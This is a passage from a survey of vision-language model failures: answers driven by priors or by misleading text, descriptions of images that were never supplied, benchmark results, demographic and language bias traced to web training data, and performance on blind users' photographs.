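*BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) more recently showed that the cause can differ from picture to picture within the same test. The experiment edited the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. One edit made the model process images at a finer scale, so that a car's logo covered 84 visual tokens instead of 21. The other taught it a counting procedure based on what is visible rather than on the typical value. The table gives the number of correct runs on four altered pictures.

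| Picture | Unedited model | Finer view only | Counting procedure only | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |
| Shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Altered bird | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Altered wolf | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |

A sharper view of the Audi logo made no difference. In its written reasoning, the unedited model named the brand and then counted "1, 2, 3, 4" along the expected rings. For the wolf, only the sharper view helped, so the model had apparently not picked up enough detail from the image.

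Zhang and colleagues chose these pictures because the unedited model usually failed on them and the edited one succeeded. The pictures show that both causes are real, but they don't show how common each is.

### False text beside the image

Text in the prompt can also mislead the language model. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 questions from each of three tests, which covered photographs, documents and mathematical figures, and added a short text to each question. The text supported the right answer in one condition, implied a wrong answer in another, and was an unrelated Wikipedia passage in the third. A sentence before it warned the model that the text might contain errors.

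They then looked at the questions for which a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. The text preference ratio is

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}}$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the shares of these questions on which the model, given both, repeated its text answer or its image answer. The results below are for photographs from VQAv2 with false text.

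| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with false text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

A model's accuracy without added text is a poor predictor of how well it handles false text. Claude Sonnet scored lowest of the six models without added text but nearly highest when false text was added. Qwen2-VL lost 35 points although it seldom repeated its text answer, presumably because the conflict often led it to an answer that matched neither source. The ratio excludes such answers.

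A larger language model reduced the bias somewhat in LLaVA-NeXT. Telling a model to focus on the image hardly helped. Qwen2-VL's ratio was 14.2% when the model was told to focus on the image and 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text. Placing the text before the image made the bias worse.

Following the text is sometimes right, since a note beside a chart may correct it. But in another of the tests, models had to identify a website's brand from its code and a screenshot, and a phishing site's code can contain any brand name. When the code contained a false name, the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were unaffected.

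Deng and colleagues suspect that the bias arises because these models learn from far more plain text than text with images. Further training on examples with added text reduced the bias, even with little data.

### Answers about images that were never supplied

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on the image is to leave the image out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, and sent them to models without any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so for 90 to 100% of the questions. The invented details included licence plates, expiry dates and diagnoses.

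Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model was never given. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an image that exists. They asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and it diagnosed a disease more often than it reported nothing wrong.

Mirages can also inflate test scores. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. On a test with four options, a model with 80% accuracy would keep 31% of that accuracy by choosing at random. But guessing explains only part of the effect. A small language model that had never processed an image was trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On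 new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10%.

The questions evidently give away many of the answers. Yet when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. They infer that models respond differently, and more cautiously, when told that the image is missing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the comparison, using a model's answers with and without the image as a clue to whether it relied on an image that was provided.

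### Why training permits mirages

The training objective helps to explain this behaviour, according to Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images. The difference between their average losses is

$$L_{\text{ignores image}}-L_{\text{best}}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where $H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains once the question $Q$ is known, and $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is what remains once the image $V$ is known as well. Suppose the question is what colour a banana is, and the answer is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise. A model that always gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.20, against 0 for one that reads the colour from the picture. If the two colours were equally common, ignoring the picture would cost 0.69. Where the question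 predicts the answer well, training has little to gain from the image.

They also argue that ordinary training data contains no questions without an image, so the loss does not depend on what a model does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model then fills in the kind of image that usually comes with such a question. People seldom publish scans that show no disease, which would explain the surplus of diseases in the models' answers.

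They also assume that the training data contains no wrong images, which is not true of web pairs. When an image is randomly mismatched with its text, the model still has to write that text, so the mismatch trains it to write rather than decline. Whether this matters after later training is unknown.

To reduce mirages, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The models were trained to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across ten open models, the share of mirages on new questions fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Blank images no longer caused any mirages, and most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

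The drawback was that models sometimes declined when the image was valid. In four training runs of the same model, they declined for between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, a range wide enough to make the method hard to rely on. General training in refusing questions did not have the same effect, so the effect seems to depend on the blank and wrong images.

### Scores from late 2026

In 2023, PaLI-X correctly answered 86.0% of the simple questions on TallyQA, a counting test, and 75.6% of the complex ones, which describe what to count. These scores are a baseline for comparison, but TallyQA uses ordinary photographs, and newer tests focus on tasks that models still do poorly.

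*PerceptionBench* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests visual skills separately. These accuracies come from its public ranking as of September 21, 2026, which *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating things | 76.7% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Relations between things | 69.7% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| Comparison | 67.0% | 56.1% | 61.7% |
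| Counting | 62.4% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| Attributes | 62.1% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| Fine-grained recognition | 55.9% | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Depth | 55.5% | 51.5% | 50.0% |

Su, Lin and colleagues published the newest results in *HumanSightBench* on November 13, 2026. Their 2,876 questions include one about how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly and no model could answer it from the text alone. A model got credit if at least one of its three attempts was right.

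OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models at 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9%. Astra scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart and 82.5% on charts and other structured images. It scored only 27.5% on counting, and no other model did better. The comparison included no Claude or Gemini models.

Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the low score reflects the questions that models still fail, not a decline in counting since PaLI-X. GPT-5.6 Sol's results illustrate how much this selection matters. It answered 62.4% of the counting questions correctly on PerceptionBench and 10.7% on this test. The result does show that people can still easily count things that the best available models cannot, even when the models get three attempts.

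Progress is clearer on tests that have stayed the same. On 128 questions from the altered-picture test of Vo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measured scores of 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for the unedited Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen model reached 91.1% with both edits. The best of the five leading models in the 2025 study had scored 20%. The two sets of questions may differ in their mix, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The bias has therefore weakened considerably, though it still accounts for many errors.

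Models from different developers vary greatly in how often they answer from common sense instead of the picture. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests this by pairing ordinary pictures with ones that defy common sense. On yes-or-no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3% for the strange pictures and 87.7% for the ordinary ones, so common sense didn't mislead it overall. GPT-5.4 scored 63.7% for the strange pictures and 93.3% for the ordinary ones.

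Other results are less encouraging. On HallusionBench, whose yes-or-no questions include some about visual illusions, GPT-6 Luna scored 74.0% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.2%. On BabyVision, a test of visual skills that children develop before they can talk, GPT-6 Luna scored 35.7% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 39.1%.

When asked a simple question about a simple scene, models now rarely deny a plainly visible object or invent an absent one. They still often accept an absent object when the wording of a question implies that it is there, and they miscount. It is less clear whether the newest models still describe images they were not given, because the leading models with published rates date from late 2025.

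*PerceptionRubrics* (2026) reports that models get most individual visual facts right but often fail when they must get all of them right. This makes long descriptions unreliable. A model that gets each of ten independent details right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

### How far the errors go back to web pairs

Papers on hallucination often name noisy captions as a cause. Toibazar and colleagues cite earlier work for this claim, but their own experiment measured which captions a judge preferred, not how many invented objects the captions contained. Zhou and colleagues also cite others for it. Nobody appears to have tested the claim directly by comparing a model trained on captions that mention things not shown in the image with a model trained on captions that don't.

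Systematic distortion in training captions is a more likely cause of invented objects than random mismatch between images and text. If captions of birthday photographs regularly mention a cake that is outside the frame, a model will learn to mention it too. Random mismatch is unlikely to be the main cause, since it would seldom lead an ideal learner to add one absent object to a caption that otherwise fits.

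The errors with altered animals and logos more likely come from plain text than from web image-text pairs. Captions rarely include the number of legs a chicken has, whereas a language model's training text contains or implies such facts. Web pairs may contribute mainly by omitting these details, since a caption that reads "chicken" gives a model no practice in counting legs and so doesn't correct its expectation that a chicken has two. Vo and colleagues found that models trained specifically to count averaged 36% on their test, about twice the score of the leading models of the time.

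Current models have also had a lot of training since their first web pairs. Qwen3-VL, for example, was trained partly on rewritten captions, and developers add questions about counts and positions with explicit answers. An error in such a model could come from the original alt-text, the model that rewrote it or the later questions. Fixing the error doesn't show where it came from either. Ahmed and colleagues removed most mirages by training on 12,000 examples, but this would presumably have worked equally well whether the mirages came from plain text or from mismatched pairs.

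## Errors by social group, region and setting of use

Chen and colleagues checked PaLI-X for unequal performance before publishing it in 2023. One test used MIAP, a collection of everyday photographs labeled for perceived gender and age. They selected photographs of exactly one person, asked the model "Is there a person in this image?" and counted the wrong answers. The table groups some of the ten shades of the Monk scale, a standard scale of skin tones.

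| Person in the photograph | Photographs | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1 to 3 (lightest) | 3,881 | 0.4% |
| Skin tone 4 | 522 | 1.5% |
| Skin tones 5 and 6 | 269 | 0.7% |
| Skin tones 7 to 10 (darkest) | 110 | 0% |
| Predominantly feminine | 2,437 | 0.5% |
| Predominantly masculine | 3,544 | 0.8% |
| Aged 0 to 2 | 17 | 0% |
| Aged 3 to 19 | 568 | 0% |
| Aged 20 to 59 | 4,925 | 0.8% |
| Over 60 | 247 | 0.8% |

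The error rates are low, but the test included too few photographs of people with dark skin to estimate their error rate precisely. Only seven photographs show people with the two darkest shades. The four darkest shades together have 110 photographs and no misses, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.7%, about seven times the rate for the lightest three. The difference between the genders is based on 43 misses and could be due to chance. The test is also lenient, because every photograph contains a person and a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score.

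Chen and colleagues also had PaLI-X caption the portraits in FairFace, a set of faces labelled by gender, age and ethnicity. Perspective, a program that rates how toxic a text is, scored the captions from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.8 were rare in every ethnic group, ranging from 0% of captions for Middle Eastern people to 0.39% for White people. Scores between 0.2 and 0.8 were more common, making up 40% of captions for Black people and 36 to 39% for the other groups.

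Age made a much larger difference. On MIAP, 72% of the captions for children up to two years old fell in that middle band, against 34% for adults under 60. The gap probably reflects Perspective more than PaLI-X. Abusive captions about babies seem unlikely, and Perspective rates the caption without the image, which Chen and colleagues warn can produce false alarms.

### Occupation words

To test PaLI-X for stereotypes, Chen and colleagues gave it celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, each with an occupation as the start of the caption. They recorded the log-perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For most occupations it was higher for women than for men, so the model associated those occupations more with men. "Secretary" and "actor" were significantly more likely for women, and "guard" and "plumber" for men.

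The pictures are of celebrities because few celebrities are secretaries or plumbers, so any difference should come from the model and not from the pictures. That reasoning doesn't apply to "actor", because many people in the set are actors.

In WebLI, the source of PaLI-X's image-text pairs, the correlations between gender and occupation look negligible. All are below 0.2 and 99% are below 0.1. But a correlation between two yes-or-no labels is necessarily small when one of them is rare. If half the images in a collection show women and half show men, the correlation between "woman" and an occupation is

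$$r=(2f-1)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all images with the occupation and $f$ is the share of those that show women. For an occupation found in one image in a thousand, 90% of them of women, $r$ is only 0.025. Even if every one showed a woman, it would be 0.03. A model that learns what usually accompanies the word "secretary" depends on $f$, which can be extreme while $r$ is tiny. The low correlations are therefore no evidence that PaLI-X got its associations from somewhere other than WebLI.

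### People in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured something closer to $f$ for a whole dataset. A detector found 277 million people in the images that were still online in 2022. They dropped the smallest detections, leaving 200 million. To label these, they had three vision-language models judge a sample, kept only the cases where the models agreed (with a slightly looser rule for mixed-gender groups), and trained a classifier on those cases.

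The classifier labels gender and race from appearance, which may not match a person's identity. In a check by human annotators, it never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Its race labels are less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier and people scored 0.64, close to the 0.65 between two people. More than half of the human figures received no race label.

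Girrbach and colleagues say CLIP models treat men as the default because about 42% of the people in the training images are men and 35% are women. I doubt this explanation because slightly more of the people in WebLI look feminine than masculine, yet models trained on its 100-billion-pair successor preferred "Male" for most random pictures. WebLI's texts contain more male pronouns than female ones, so the gender balance of the text may matter more than that of the images.

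The researchers then examined images whose captions contain any of 63 words about crime. Men appear in these images 57% more often than in the dataset generally, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people about three times as often. White and East Asian people appear 22% less often. The person shown may be a suspect, but may also be a police officer, a victim or a lawyer. A matching model cannot distinguish these roles from the pairing alone, and it learns to associate the crime word with whoever is shown.

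### Predicting a model's bias from its data

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare a dataset with the models trained on it, word by word. They used more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions containing it whose images show only women or only men, and computed the share with women. The model's bias for a word $c$ is

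$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\,s(x,c)-\text{mean}_{x\in M}\,s(x,c)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(x,c)}$$

where $s(x,c)$ is the score of image $x$ with the word, and $F$ and $M$ are sets of images of women and men. A positive value means that the word fits the women's images better.

A linear fit on the share of women predicted 57 to 71% of the variation in a CLIP model's bias, depending on the test images. The fit was best with images from LAION. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on subsets of LAION-5B, the figure was about 64%. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not White.

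This is the most direct link so far between captions and a model's stereotypes, but it is still a correlation. The evidence lacks a comparison with a model trained on other data. Concepts that are rare in one web dataset tend to be rare in others, and the same may well hold for stereotypes, so LAION's figures might predict the bias of a model trained without LAION almost as well. A good fit also doesn't show whether training exaggerates a bias, because a line can fit well whatever its slope.

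### The label "criminal"

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared open CLIP models of the same design, trained on either LAION-400M or the five times larger LAION-2B-en. The test images were portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. Each model gave each portrait one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the percentage of portraits each model labelled "criminal". The small model has 151 million weights and the large one 428 million.

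| Portraits of | Small, 400 million pairs | Small, 2 billion | Large, 400 million | Large, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 | 80 | 12 | 77 |
| Latino men | 98 | 51 | 2 | 71 |
| White men | 89 | 33 | 8 | 61 |
| Asian men | 89 | 10 | 0 | 29 |
| Black women | 81 | 8 | 21 | 41 |
| White women | 9 | 1 | 2 | 23 |

More training data made the small model much less likely to choose "criminal" and the large model much more likely. The paper emphasizes the large model's increase, but "criminal" mostly replaced another hostile label. For Black men, the large model's use of "criminal" rose by about 63 points while its use of "suspicious person" fell by 65, and its use of "human being" barely changed. The pattern was the same for Latino men. The large model trained on less data had already given most of the men in these two groups a hostile label.

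The results differed for women, with the figure for "human being" falling 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. For White and Latina women, nearly all of that drop went to the two hostile labels.

The ranking of the groups of men is more consistent than the effect of dataset size. When trained on two billion pairs, both models labelled Black men as criminal most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian men. Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing "human being" with a synonym or changing the list of labels could reverse the results, and that they could not control batch size or training length. LAION-2B-en also had a looser filter, so size was not the only difference between the datasets.

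An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed these errors. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), which used the same portraits, training on the larger dataset raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5% but halved the average probability that the model assigned to "human being". *DataComp* (2023), the paper behind the filtering benchmark, reports that its models almost never gave a human face a non-human label but mistook 21% of Black men, 19% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men in FairFace for women.

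### Does balancing the data help?

The best way to find out whether the data causes a bias is to change the data and train again. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did this with more than 150 models, most of them trained on a billion pairs from WebLI. They gave every pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, chosen so that

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\,]\,\right|\le\epsilon_D\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,]\,\right|\le\epsilon_R$$

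Here $s_k$ is 1 if the pair shows or mentions group $k$ and 0 if not, $\pi_k$ is the share the group should have, $y_r$ is 1 if occupation $r$ appears, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and the two $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The first condition removes the link between group and occupation, and the second gives the group its intended overall share. If 80 pairs about nurses show women and 20 show men, and the target is one half, weights of 0.25 for the women's pairs and 1 for the men's would meet the target. The program then samples pairs according to their weights. In this case it could keep about 90% of the data.

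Balancing the training data reduced both kinds of bias the team measured. The first is a preference for "man" or "woman" when a picture gives no evidence of either. It depended mostly on the data the model saw last, so training on balanced pairs for only the final tenth of the run largely removed it. The second is the model's association of gender with occupation, which changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, early or late, so a short correction at the end does little. Without balancing, longer training strengthened this association, as one would expect if the model is learning a regular pattern in its captions.

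The researchers also tried to remove indirect links. A model may associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. Breaking the link between gender and a list of such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase", further reduced the preference for one gender on unrelated pictures. But occupation bias was worse than when the data was balanced without the proxies, probably because the program could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

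The largest test used SigLIP, ten billion training examples and a filter for the quality of image-text pairs. The model was given images of one random man and one random woman and had to pick the person with a given occupation. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often it picked the man and how often it picked the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

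| Test images | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 29.9 means the model chooses one gender about 65% of the time. Balancing removed between an eighth and a quarter of the gap, or slightly more on MIAP. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the training pairs cause part of the bias. They may also cause some of the remaining bias, because automatic labels for gender and occupation miss many cases and the indirect links remain. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but not sufficient.

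Balancing the data does not necessarily make the model worse. In the smaller experiments, it improved classification but harmed image search because it removed pictures of people, which are rarely needed for ImageNet classification but often needed for COCO image search. With SigLIP and filtered data, both tasks improved slightly, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

### What English-only filtering costs

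Developers of matching models often keep only pairs with English text, as they did for CLIP and the main version of ALIGN. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filtering by training SigLIP on three versions of WebLI: the English pairs only, the pairs in all languages, and those same multilingual pairs with all text machine-translated into English. Each model processed ten billion examples, and the results are averages over three runs.

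| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks (Google Landmarks) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO image to text, R@1 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
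| COCO text to image, R@1 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

The English-only filter helps on ImageNet and COCO but hurts on the other four tests, most on landmarks. The model trained with it mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for Notre-Dame in Montreal. About half of the gain on landmarks from removing the filter came only after translation, presumably because the test supplies the names in English.

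Dollar Street records each household's income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with less than 200 dollars a month and 62.4% in those with about 2,000 dollars or more. Training on translated worldwide data reduced the gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so English-only filtering widens the gap but doesn't account for most of it. Poorer homes may contain things that look less like what the English class names usually describe, and worldwide web data still contains few pictures of them.

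Predicting the country where a photograph was taken is a more sensitive test. With 25 labelled examples per country, accuracy on GeoDE was 23.2% for the English-only encoder and 36.5% for the one trained on translated worldwide data. This test does not use the text encoder, so the filter had removed visual information as well as names.

The two goals compete, but developers can partly achieve both. A model trained on worldwide data, then on English pairs for the last sixth of the run, scored 70.3% on ImageNet, the same as a model trained only on English pairs, and 45.9% on landmarks, two points higher than the English-only model. A model trained on an equal mix of the two sets from the start scored 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues also repeated the comparison after removing about 60% of the pairs with a quality filter trained on worldwide data. The main findings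 held, so developers can filter for quality without restricting the data to English.

### Scores in other languages

PaLI captions images in many languages, and its scores differ widely among them. On Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 images with captions by native speakers, its CIDEr score was 98.1 in English, 36.5 in Chinese, 35.8 in Romanian and 31.3 in Hindi. Chen and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a ranking of how well the model serves each language, because CIDEr depends on the structure of a language's words and sentences.

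PaLI-X's captioning scores support the warning about comparing languages. It scored 75.3 in Thai and 36.1 in Chinese, although Chinese is far more common on the web. Neither language puts spaces between words, so the score depends on how a program splits the text. In a language with many word endings, a correct caption can fail to match the reference caption because one word has a different ending.

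To get around this, Chen and colleagues translated PaLI's captions for 600 images from six languages into English and scored them all against the same English captions. By this measure, quality was "fairly consistent" across languages. Translation can repair clumsy grammar, so this check detects wrong content better than bad writing. But in the paper's ethics statement, they write that the quality of generated text varies by language.

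Question answering allows a fairer comparison between languages, because the questions in the xGQA test are translations of one English set and the answers are always in English. PaLI answered 54.2% of the questions correctly in English and between 50.0% (Bengali) and 52.2% (German) in seven other languages, a small drop of 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training data in other languages improved PaLI's captioning. When Chen and colleagues trained a small PaLI on only WebLI's English pairs, captioning in other languages stayed very poor even after further training on translated captions. Using all languages also raised the English COCO captioning score by about two points. The apparent conflict with the COCO results of Pouget and colleagues may arise because they tested search without any training on COCO, whereas PaLI was tested on captioning after further training on COCO.

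The evidence on social bias across languages is less certain. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP and concluded that each has a stronger gender bias than its English-only baseline, but their table doesn't support this. For crime words on FairFace, an English-only CLIP has a gender skew of 1.19, and the three multilingual models have 0.07, 0.87 and 1.00.

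### Photographs by blind people

Sighted people took most test images. VizWiz consists of photographs that blind people took, with the questions they asked about them. The photographers can't check whether the object is in focus or in the frame, and many of their questions concern printed text. The table compares three models' accuracy on VizWiz and on the standard VQAv2 test, after further training on examples from each.

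| Model | VQAv2 | VizWiz | VizWiz, with a separate text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 82.1 | 65.4 | not reported |
| PaLI | 84.3 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| PaLI-X | 86.1 | 70.9 | 74.6 |

PaLI-X is usually reported as scoring 74.6% on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photos, and 86.1% on VQAv2. Only the VizWiz score includes help from a program that reads text in the image. Without that program on either test, the gap is 15 points. PaLI-X is much larger than PaLI, but it scored only 1.8 points higher on VQAv2 and 0.2 higher on VizWiz. Adding the text-reading program raised the VizWiz score by 3.7 points, so it helped these users far more than the larger model did.

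Poor photographs explain only part of the gap. VQAv2 also has a much larger training set and different questions, and people may agree less about the right answer when a picture is blurred. Still, a developer who judged a model for an assistive app by its VQAv2 score would expect about one wrong answer in seven and get more than one in four.

### Reports from practice

A benchmark measures how often a model is wrong, but not what its errors lead to. In a diary study, blind users of an image-description app write down what they asked, what the app answered and what they did next. The diaries can show that someone asks about medicine labels every day and never about giraffes, or that a wrong colour is only a nuisance while a wrong dose is dangerous. But users can't record an error they never discover, so diaries undercount the confident, plausible errors that matter most.

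Clinical studies can fill this gap, because a biopsy or a later scan may reveal what an image showed. They are especially important because medical benchmarks can mislead. For example, a text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions. A trial with hospital patients would test whether the model uses the image and whether doctors catch its mistakes or accept them.

Neither kind of study can trace an error back to noisy web pairs. When a product misreads a pill bottle, the error could come from the image encoder, the language model, later training on questions and answers, the text reader if there is one, or the way the interface crops the photograph. The company may also replace the model halfway through the study. Users' cameras, lighting and questions also differ from those in any benchmark, and any of these differences can produce the same wrong answer.

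To isolate the effect of the training data, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in their captions and give both to the same users through the same app, without telling them which is which. Training two models is affordable for models that match images to text, as the balancing and language experiments show. For a large text-generating model, only the developer could do this, and it would have to pay for the whole training run twice.
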